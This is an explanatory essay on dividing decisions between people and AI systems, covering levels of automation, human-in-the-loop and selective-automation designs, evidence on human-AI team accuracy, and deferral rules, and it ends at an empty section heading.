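# Dividing Decisions Between People and AI in Medicine, Driving, Logistics, Manufacturing, Finance and Education

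## What is divided between person and machine

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does and which parts a machine does. Research on it began in American aviation in 1951, when the machines were radar sets, autopilots and early computers. Hospitals, carmakers, warehouses, factories, banks and schools now face the same choice with AI systems. Many of these systems learn a task from examples, so they can do work that nobody knew how to write down as rules.

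An organization can hand a decision to a machine in whole or in part. A hospital that buys software for reading scans could let the software report on its own, or have it mark suspicious spots for a radiologist who then writes the report. The software might be much the same either way, but the choice determines who looks at a case before the results affect the patient's care, and so who can catch a mistake.

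### Subtasks and decisions

Crowston and Bolici (2019), in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, argue that automation should be studied by task rather than by job, because a job is a bundle of tasks and some are far easier to automate than others. Public debate is mostly about whole jobs, such as whether AI will replace radiologists or lorry drivers. Their main example is the computer support specialist, for whom the US Department of Labor's occupational database lists 16 tasks, starting with answering users' questions and overseeing the daily performance of the systems. A program might well answer the questions, but someone still has to notice that there is a problem, collect the facts, explain the diagnosis and put in the fix. The tasks also depend on one another. Specialists learn from users' questions when a system has started to go wrong, so they need another way to find out once a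 program takes over answering them.

The useful unit is therefore the subtask, a part of a job that an employer can assign separately, such as reading a scan or approving a payment. How narrowly to define a subtask is a choice, and it affects what people claim for their machines. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) observe in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Some of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Those cars were fully autonomous if the task was following an empty road, but if the task was fetching groceries, even the cars that finished the course might have been far from autonomous. An outsider learns very little from a firm's announcement that it has automated a task without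 knowing where that task begins and ends.

Doing the work is also different from holding decision authority, which is the power to settle what happens in a case. A machine can do nearly all the work without holding any authority, as when software drafts a diagnosis that a doctor then approves or rejects. In other cases the machine decides, as when a loan officer enters an applicant's details and a scoring program returns yes or no. Johnson and colleagues likewise distinguish between getting the options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the other party about it. They add that whoever gathers the options can filter them, so if the person choosing has no other way to learn what the options are, it is not obvious which of the two has more power.

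### From air traffic control to four stages

The 1951 research began because the US Air Navigation Development Board wanted a better air traffic control system and needed to know what pilots and controllers should do in it. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) sketched four possibilities: a fully automatic system, an automatic system monitored by people, a semi-automatic system in which people routinely performed certain critical functions, and a system in which people kept primary control, helped by better displays and computers.

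To help choose among these, the group of ten psychologists compared the abilities of people and machines in eleven statements, later known as the Fitts list. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They judged that machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and calculating, and doing many things at once.

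The comparison has dated, as Fitts and colleagues knew it would when they wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build. In 1951 they judged people better at perceiving patterns, but machine-learning systems now pick up patterns from large sets of examples, and Crowston and Bolici list detecting skin cancers among the uses of these systems. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) explains that designers who took the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. But Fitts and colleagues also named cost, training and the upkeep of skills as considerations. Many engineers nevertheless followed the list without question, while some critics hold that comparing abilities is the wrong way to divide work.

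The Fitts list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, instead described ten levels of automation. They were studying underwater vehicles that a person steers from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a robot to do such work alone, so the practical question was how much of it to hand to a computer. In the condensed version that most later writers use, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person always (level 7), on request (level 8) or when it decides to (level 9). At level 10 it acts and ignores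 the person altogether.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is significant because the system no longer waits for an absent supervisor before acting.

Later engineers applied this scale well beyond its purpose. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table covered "a single elemental decisive step". Most jobs contain many steps, which need not all be at the same level. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this problem by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can then set the level separately for each stage, for instance by automating much of the gathering but very little of the choosing.

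Specialists disagree about how much this helps. Jamieson and Skraaning accept much of a critique by the researcher Kaber and share his concern that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns. Much of the disagreement is about whether designers can use the stage and level to predict how people will behave. The four stages seem adequate for naming the parts of a task, and Crowston and Bolici apply them to machine learning with little change.

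### An invoice in four stages

Suppose a firm orders 40 chairs at £120 each and receives an invoice for £4,800. Gathering information means reading the invoice and recording the supplier, order number, amount and bank account. Analysing it means comparing those details with the order and the warehouse's delivery record. The record shows only 38 chairs, so the invoice is £240 too high. Choosing means deciding whether to pay in full, pay £4,560, or hold the invoice and phone the supplier. Acting means sending the money.

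Decision authority is exercised at the third stage, but mistakes can enter at any of the four. If software misreads one digit of the bank account number while gathering information, the amounts still match and the approver sees the right price for real chairs, but the money may go to a stranger. If the matching software never checks the delivery record, the approver does not know there is anything to decide. This is an everyday example of the filtering problem that Johnson and colleagues describe.

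Machine learning usually adds a threshold to the third stage. The system produces a score, as Crowston and Bolici explain, and the threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose the software gives each invoice a probability of being correct, and the firm pays any invoice that scores above 0.98. The manager who chose 0.98 has in effect decided thousands of cases in advance, without seeing them. The number is informative only if the software is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the invoices it scores at 0.98, about 98 in 100 should be correct.

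### Three divisions of the same job

Crowston and Bolici reviewed 131 press articles in English, Italian and Russian and sorted the ways employers already use machine learning into decision support, complete automation, and blended decision-making, which falls between the two. The invoice job shows the differences in more detail if we assume the firm receives 1,000 invoices a month, or about 50 each working day.

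**A clerk approves every payment.** The software reads each invoice, matches it and recommends paying or holding it. The software sends the money only if the clerk approves. This arrangement corresponds to level 5 and has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The clerk and the software collaborate at the choosing stage, since both contribute to the same subtask and the clerk makes the final choice.

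How useful the approval is depends on what the clerk does with the recommendation. A clerk who has seen 900 sound recommendations and signs the next without opening the order shows automation bias, which means giving the machine's answer too much weight. A clerk who redoes every match by hand and disregards the software even where it is more reliable shows the opposite fault, automation neglect. Most collaboration is meant to achieve complementarity, where person and machine together do better than either would alone.

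**A clerk watches and can stop payments.** The software performs all four stages, but it lists the day's payments each morning and waits until four o'clock to send them, so the clerk has time to step in. This is called having a human on the loop, which means that the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. A clerk who changes "pay" to "hold" overrides the software, replacing its decision with another. With the delay, this is level 6. If the firm removes the delay and has the software report each payment afterwards, it becomes level 7, and the clerk can only try to recover money already sent.

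Fitts and colleagues had doubts about this kind of watching as early as 1951. They wrote that long stretches of inactivity leave people bored and inattentive, and that a monitor who has not been following events cannot take over intelligently when the machine fails. Passing control from machine to person during a task is called a handover, and it matters far more in a moving car than in an accounts office. They proposed that, in general, machines should monitor people. In the invoice job, this might mean a program that blocks a clerk from paying the same bill twice. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in the foreword that readers might dispute the point and that research could settle it.

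Under selective automation, the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. The software pays any invoice that scores above 0.98 without a clerk's review and sends all others to the clerk. Passing a case to a person is called deferral. Either the machine's uncertainty or a fixed rule can trigger it. For instance, the firm might send the clerk every invoice above £10,000 and every invoice with a new bank account, whatever its score.

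Suppose 850 of the 1,000 invoices meet the threshold and the other 150 go to the clerk. The firm has automated the decision for the 850, because a machine settles them without a person reviewing each one, while a person still decides the 150. No single level of the ten describes both groups. If the 850 have an average score of 0.99 and the scores are calibrated, about eight or nine of them will be wrong, and nobody will check those before the firm pays. A higher threshold would let fewer errors through but give the clerk more work.

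Role separation gives the machine and the person different cases or different steps, so that they do not both judge the same thing. Selective automation is one form of it. A firm could also separate the roles by step, having software read and match without making a recommendation and a clerk decide alone.

The arrangement affects who can catch the misread bank account, and when. A clerk who approves every payment can catch it by opening the original invoice, though nothing in the software's summary suggests a need to. A clerk who monitors the payments has until four o'clock to find this one among about 50. If the software pays the clear cases itself and this one scores well, the supplier may be the first to notice, when the money doesn't arrive. In all three cases, the firm still owes the supplier. Who has to explain the loss inside the firm depends on who had the authority to decide and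 who designed the arrangement.

| Division | Who can notice an error | Until when someone can undo it | Who is answerable inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves every payment (human in the loop) | The clerk, on every invoice; afterwards the supplier or an auditor | Until the clerk approves; after that the firm must recover the money | The clerk for the approval; the manager who chose the software for what it shows the clerk |
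| A clerk watches and can stop payments (human on the loop) | The clerk, on the invoices the clerk happens to check; afterwards the supplier or an auditor | Until four o'clock; after that the firm must recover the money | The clerk on watch; the manager who set the delay and the clerk's workload |
| The software pays the clear cases and defers the rest (selective automation) | The clerk, on deferred invoices only; for the others, the supplier or an auditor after payment | Deferred invoices: until the clerk approves. Others: only by recovering the money | The clerk for deferred invoices; the manager who set the threshold and the rules for the others |

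## The view that a person should decide every consequential case

The first way of dividing the invoice job was to have a clerk approve every payment. Many people would divide any consequential decision the same way, letting the machine recommend but having a person decide. A case is consequential if a mistake could seriously harm someone or would be hard to undo, as with a cancer diagnosis or a refused loan. People who hold this view don't usually insist that a person make the trivial choices too.

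Whoever decides also has to catch the machine's errors and answer for the result. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses.

Accountability alone would be a weak reason to have a person decide. Defenders of the view also claim that people have knowledge the machine lacks, that people and machines make mistakes on different cases, and that those affected want a person to decide.

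### What a person can add

Suppose the supplier of the 40 chairs phoned yesterday to say that the two missing ones are on a later van. The clerk who took the call knows this, but the software has no record of it. Patients seem to have a similar concern about medical AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would neglect their unique circumstances.

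How long this advantage lasts depends on what information the employer gives the machine. A firm that transcribes its phone calls, for example, could give the machine the transcripts. The advantage is also hard to see in experiments, because researchers often give the person and the machine the same information.

A person who has no more information than an AI model can still help if the two are wrong about different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that checks 1,000 diagnoses. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician therefore makes 95 errors and the model 75, but someone who could always tell which of the two was right would make only 15.

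No clinician can always tell whether their own answer or the model's is right. Exactly one of them is right in 140 cases, and in 80 of those it is the model. A clinician who settled these disagreements by tossing a coin would get about 70 of them wrong. Adding the 15 cases both get wrong makes about 85 errors, compared with 95 for the clinician alone and 75 for the model. To beat the model, the clinician has to choose the right answer in more than 80 of the 140 disagreements, or about 57%. Much of the dispute over this view is about whether people can do that.

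The example also shows why a hospital should not assume that the clinician's and the model's errors are independent. If they were, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, but in the example both are wrong in 15. Amoei and colleagues expect some overlap because hard cases are often hard for everyone. On mammograms, for instance, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to count shared errors on its own cases before it adopts a model, and they know of no published count of this kind.

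### Pooling the answers of doctors and models

There is good evidence that doctors and AI models make mistakes on different cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, used 2,133 vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Physicians on an online platform had already given 40,762 diagnoses of these cases. The researchers gave the same text to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank the five most likely diagnoses.

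They then combined the lists with a formula. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases.

Pooling diagnoses works when the sources make different mistakes but their support for the right answer adds up. Suppose three equally weighted sources each rank a different wrong diagnosis first and the right one second. Each wrong diagnosis scores 1, while the right one gets half a point from each source and wins with 1.5, even though every source alone would have got the case wrong.

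Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but adding a single physician improved all five. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The models also agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model adds less variety than a physician does.

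This supports the claim about errors, but it is weaker support for leaving the decision to a person. No physician in the study saw a model's answer or approved the final list, so in effect the formula decided. The gains may also be smaller today, because the models are several generations old and adding physicians helped the best model least. Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper bound, because the platform's editors may have favoured cases with teaching value over the common, straightforward ones typical of a clinic.

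Pooling human and AI forecasts can also fail. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest in which human experts and language models predicted how new ventures would turn out. No pairing of a person with a model did better than the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did alone, even when that model was paired with the best expert. Adding a weaker forecaster to a stronger one generally made the forecasts worse.

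### Teams that see the machine's answer and then decide

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) left the decision with people in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On the bonus questions, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving the answer that counted.

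The players' own first answers were right 42.8% of the time, an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who knew which of the two AIs to trust on every question would have scored 77.6%. The teams beat that figure partly because the players sometimes knew what neither AI did. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the AIs had started with the right answer, the discussion produced it.

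So people can pass the test from the hospital example, at least here. This is partly because each team had two AIs to compare. When players changed their answer, the most common reason they gave was that the AIs agreed with each other. Players also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which a team picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Players who relied on the AIs' confidence scores did barely better than chance.

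The players still tended to favor AI answers that agreed with their own. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

An important limitation is that the question writers deliberately targeted the different weaknesses of people and machines. This almost guarantees that the two will err on different questions, and patients are not selected this way. The AI teammates also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. The tournament shows that skilled people can use a machine's advice well when they have something to contribute, but not how often they will.

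### What people want to keep

A person might want a human decision even if it is somewhat less accurate, and surveys give some idea of how common this preference is. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked American online workers about 100 tasks, from housework to medical diagnosis. For each task, respondents chose between no AI, a person leading with AI assisting, AI leading with a person assisting, and full automation. The most popular choice was for the person to lead, and none of the 100 tasks had an average answer that amounted to full automation.

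Half of the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else to do it, which is closer to a patient's position. Both groups preferred the person to lead. Each group gave only about five answers per task, so the survey is weak evidence about any single task, but the preference across all tasks is clear enough.

Workers gave similar answers about their own jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), as summarized by Wheeler and colleagues, covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

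Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 everyday and work tasks. They ran the survey between April and July 2026, when AI agents could already do many such tasks from start to finish. Each person rated nine tasks by how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Of the answers, 15.0% were "the entire amount", 16.0% were "none", and the rest were in between. People most wanted to hand over travel and communication, and least wanted to hand over mental-health support.

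The survey also asked how much collaboration between person and AI each task needed. After adjusting for trust, the type of task and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that these answers were unrelated to how much automation people wanted. The written answers suggest why someone might want a lot of both. One respondent wanted to hand over the work of scheduling but keep the authority, with an AI that would find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

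Only 8.8% of the usable written answers in the 2026 survey explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final say, which weakens the survey's support for this view. However, some people may have taken this control for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task.

People do want to keep a role for themselves, but they don't seem to decide what to delegate by how consequential a task is. Lubars and Tan found no significant correlation between how risky people thought a task was and how much of it they would delegate. Trust in the AI was the best predictor. Trust was also a strong predictor in the 2026 survey, while a task's effects on other people's well-being were not a significant one after adjustment. People's preferences may also change as they use AI, since respondents who had already used it for a task wanted more of that task automated.

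### How well people use the last word

The main objection is that people who make the final decision often make it badly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. These experiments supplied 370 separate results. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, which is very close to what this view recommends.

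The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means one group scored 2.3 points lower on average than the other.

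On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Statisticians consider this a small effect. Malone called the result "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% when they saw an AI's answer before deciding. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so a website would have classified more reviews correctly by using the AI alone. The same researchers used the same design for photographs of birds, with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI.

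| Task | AI alone | People alone | People deciding with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Trivia questions (Gor and colleagues) | 59.4% for an AI picked at random; 77.6% for the right pick every time | 42.8% | 81.7% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The wider data fit this: people and AI together outperformed either alone on tasks where people were stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). This is a serious problem for the view that a person should decide every consequential case, because as AI improves, it will be stronger than people at more tasks.

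### Replies to the objection

Defenders can point out that the same combinations of people and AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64). If the law or ethics rules out leaving a case to the machine, the unaided person is the right comparison, and the machine is clearly worth having. This is a good reply for anyone who already has another reason to want a person in charge, but it isn't itself such a reason, because it starts from the premise that a person must decide.

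Combinations also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at choosing between given options. The average effect was g = 0.19 for creation tasks, though too uncertain to rule out zero, and −0.27 for choices. I don't think this does much to support the view, because most of the decisions that worry people, such as whether to treat a patient or lend money, are choices.

A more promising reply is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, and participants got no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only ten papers included any conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better on average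 than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), compared with worse in the conditions without feedback (g = −0.17). Explanations from the AI were associated with losses when people got no feedback and with gains when they did.

The trivia teams, who could watch their AI teammates succeed and fail over several rounds, fit this account well. But the evidence is tentative, because the range of plausible values for the difference just includes zero and none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant. Feedback is also harder to arrange at work. The accounts clerk hears from an unpaid supplier fairly soon, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

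The losses from combining people and AI have persisted in the larger body of work on newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the losses were fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

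The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the new analysis shows the same pattern as the old one, with almost no studies in common. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

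### Keeping the person but hiding the advice

Someone who accepts all this could still keep a person in every case but change whether the person or the AI gives an opinion first. A second opinion is worth less if its author has already seen the first. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model either answered before the clinician or saw the clinician's diagnoses first. In 58 sampled cases, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it went second and 3% of the time when it went first.

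In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with existing data from ten sets of decisions, including skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of re-arrest. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

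The reason is how people respond when the AI disagrees with them. Those who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right in about six out of ten disagreements, so this automation neglect left them with the right answer in only about half, fewer than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The tie-breakers chose the right answer about six times in ten, roughly what always following the AI would achieve, and a person still judged every case.

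This procedure would require a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also lets through more of the AI's mistakes when the first person and the AI disagree, since tie-breakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. It would suit a hospital that can spare a senior doctor for disputed scans better than a firm with one accounts clerk.

Even with a tie-breaker, the person and the machine both judge the same case, and that duplication may be part of the problem. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned the person and the machine separate subtasks in advance, which is too few to show whether doing so helps. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided some of the work did better than those that did not, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments may have differed in other ways.

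## The view that cases and steps should be split between machine and person

An employer can avoid this duplication by giving the person and the machine different work. On this view, the machine should make the decisions it makes better than people do, and people should make the rest. Supporters disagree about whether to divide the work by type of task, by step within a task, or by individual case.

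### Splitting by type of task

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk (how much harm an error would do) and complexity (how much ambiguity and thought the task involves). The AI works alone when both are low, as with a routine request for time off, and assists a person in the middle of the range, as with inspecting infrastructure. When both are high, as with medical diagnosis, a person leads and the AI acts as an adversary, challenging the person's reasoning. AI can partly automate simple but dangerous tasks, such as dispensing medication, but only under strict human oversight. People's preferences can override this scheme, as when a parent wants to read the bedtime story even if a machine could do it.

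Other writers sort tasks differently. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) considers how much a task varies. It favors automating routine tasks and having people and AI collaborate on new ones, where neither has a ready solution. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, start from what the user knows. Someone who could do the task unaided can check the AI's output, while someone who knows nothing about the task is likely to accept it.

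Splitting work by type is easy to run because a manager can write the list in advance and everyone knows who answers for which task. But there is little evidence about where the boundaries should lie, and Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme still needs validation in particular fields. They also contradict themselves by saying that nothing justifies leaving AI out of a task entirely, then recommending that it be left out for medium-risk patients whose condition is highly uncertain.

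A bigger problem is that cases of the same type differ. When a company pays invoices, a regular bill from a familiar supplier is easy, but a bill for 40 chairs when only 38 arrived takes some thought. A single rule for all invoices either wastes a clerk's time on the easy ones or leaves the software to settle the hard ones.

### Splitting by step or by case

*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three finer divisions that the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol have proposed for radiology.

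Two of the three models split the work by step. In the AI-first model, software does the first step, such as assembling the patient's history from medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the scan, and software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. The third model, case allocation, splits the work by case, so that software handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. For example, software might clear the normal scans and pass the abnormal ones to a radiologist. A hospital could also switch between models, using AI-first for chest X-rays overnight and doctor-first when it is teaching junior doctors.

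Rajpurkar argues that "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". Separate roles would mostly spare them that choice. The approach is still a proposal, and he and Topol want hospitals to pilot it and measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

The three models differ in how people would catch a mistake. If the software leaves an earlier cancer out of the history, the radiologist may not know to look for its return. A draft report is safer, because the radiologist has already read the scan and can compare the two. Under case allocation, no radiologist sees the scans that the software clears, so a missed tumor is discovered only if the hospital audits a sample or the patient falls ill. Whoever approved the software and its threshold is accountable within the hospital.

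### A rule for splitting by case

Case allocation needs a rule for deciding which cases go where. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky derive one for tasks with two possible answers. Their example is checking whether statements are true or false.

Suppose calibrated software gives each statement a probability x of being true. If the software judges a statement alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below 0.5. A "true" answer is right with probability x and a "false" answer with probability 1 − x, so the software's accuracy is the larger of the two, max{x, 1 − x}.

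The alternative is to show x to a person, who can combine it with their own knowledge and research before answering. V(x) is the probability that this person is right. No formula gives V(x), so someone has to measure it by giving people many statements with different values of x and counting how often they are right. The rule is to automate a case when max{x, 1 − x} is greater than V(x), and otherwise give it to a person.

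Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x) in an experiment with members of the public. Three of their estimates show how the rule works:

| Probability that the statement is true (x) | Machine alone is right | Person who sees x is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Machine |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Machine |

For every 1,000 statements rated at 0.81, automation gives 20 more correct answers. For every 1,000 rated at 0.57, a person gives 70 more.

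A person who sees a rating of 0.81 does worse than the machine, even though they could match it by always answering "true". Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would depart from the machine's answer only with good reason, and so would never do worse on average. Automating a case can therefore improve accuracy only if people use the machine's answer badly. If training could fix that, the remaining argument for automation would be cost.

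### Adding the cost of a review and of each kind of error

The rule so far ignores the cost of a reviewer's time. Suppose a wrong answer costs L and a review costs k. Giving a case to a person prevents V(x) − max{x, 1 − x} errors on average, so it is worth doing only if (V(x) − max{x, 1 − x}) × L > k. People in the experiment took about 47 seconds per statement, which costs just under 20p at a wage of £15 an hour. At x = 0.57, a review prevents 0.07 errors on average, so it is worth paying for only if a wrong answer costs more than about £2.80.

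This is a more general form of a rule that Chow published in 1970. In Chow's rule, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes it, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a penalty of c. The software should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c, so if c is 0.2, it answers above 0.8. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, the two rules agree, with c equal to k divided by L. If the reviewer makes mistakes, c must also include the chance of one, which varies from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which c can vary in this way.

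The two kinds of error may also have different costs. Suppose paying a wrong invoice costs the firm £200, holding a correct one costs £20 in apologies and late fees, and a review costs £4. For simplicity, assume the clerk is always right. If the software gives an invoice a probability x of being correct, paying it automatically has an expected cost of £200 × (1 − x), which is less than £4 when x is above 0.98. Holding it automatically has an expected cost of £20 × x, which is less than £4 when x is below 0.2. The clerk should therefore review every invoice with x between 0.2 and 0.98. The range is lopsided because a wrong payment costs ten times as much as a wrong hold.

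Chow's original rule depends only on the machine's confidence. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel added a prediction about the person and called the approach learning to defer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which one software component, the classifier, answers cases and another, the rejector, chooses whether to use that answer or pass the case to an expert. Developers train both on past cases for which they have the expert's answer and the correct one. Training aims to minimize the sum of the classifier's errors on cases where its answer is used and the expert's errors on cases passed on.

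The best possible rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Suppose the classifier is 70% likely to be right on each of two cases. The rejector should send the expert the case that the expert has a 90% chance of getting right, and leave the classifier the one where the expert's chance is only 60%. Chow's rule with a fixed c would treat both cases the same way.

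### Testing the rule on fact-checking

The test by Agarwal and colleagues is valuable because very few experiments had divided work between people and AI in advance. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements from a database of claims based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. Beside each statement they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, had no internet access, but participants could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

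To calibrate GPT-4o, the researchers sorted its raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in that group that were true.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but results differed widely between cases. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5, which is no better than a guess, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants did worse than GPT-4o alone, so the rule was to automate those cases and give people the ones in between.

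In September 2024 the researchers tested this division on 2,000 new participants. Each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table shows four of these arrangements, along with GPT-4o alone. When a statement was automated, the person's time is counted as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | A person's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Split by case; people see the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
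| Split by case; people do not see it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see it | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and do not see it | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Machine alone | 73.3% | none |

Splitting the cases was more accurate than both the machine alone and people who decided every case with the machine's help. The gains were small, at 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points, but neither is likely to be due to chance. The saving in time was much larger, as people spent less than half as much time as when they decided every case.

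Showing people the AI's probability on their share of the cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero. This makes sense, because people received the cases on which the AI was unsure. Closer collaboration would also have added little. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical combination of a person's judgement and the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than the split.

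People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they overrated their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting people's distrust of the AI. People also put less effort into cases where the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 0.5.

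Agarwal and colleagues predict that exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people give it more weight would slightly lower accuracy once people learned to correct for the exaggeration. Accuracy would be 73.3%, compared with 73.5% if people were shown the AI's actual confidence.

### When a person has to decide every case

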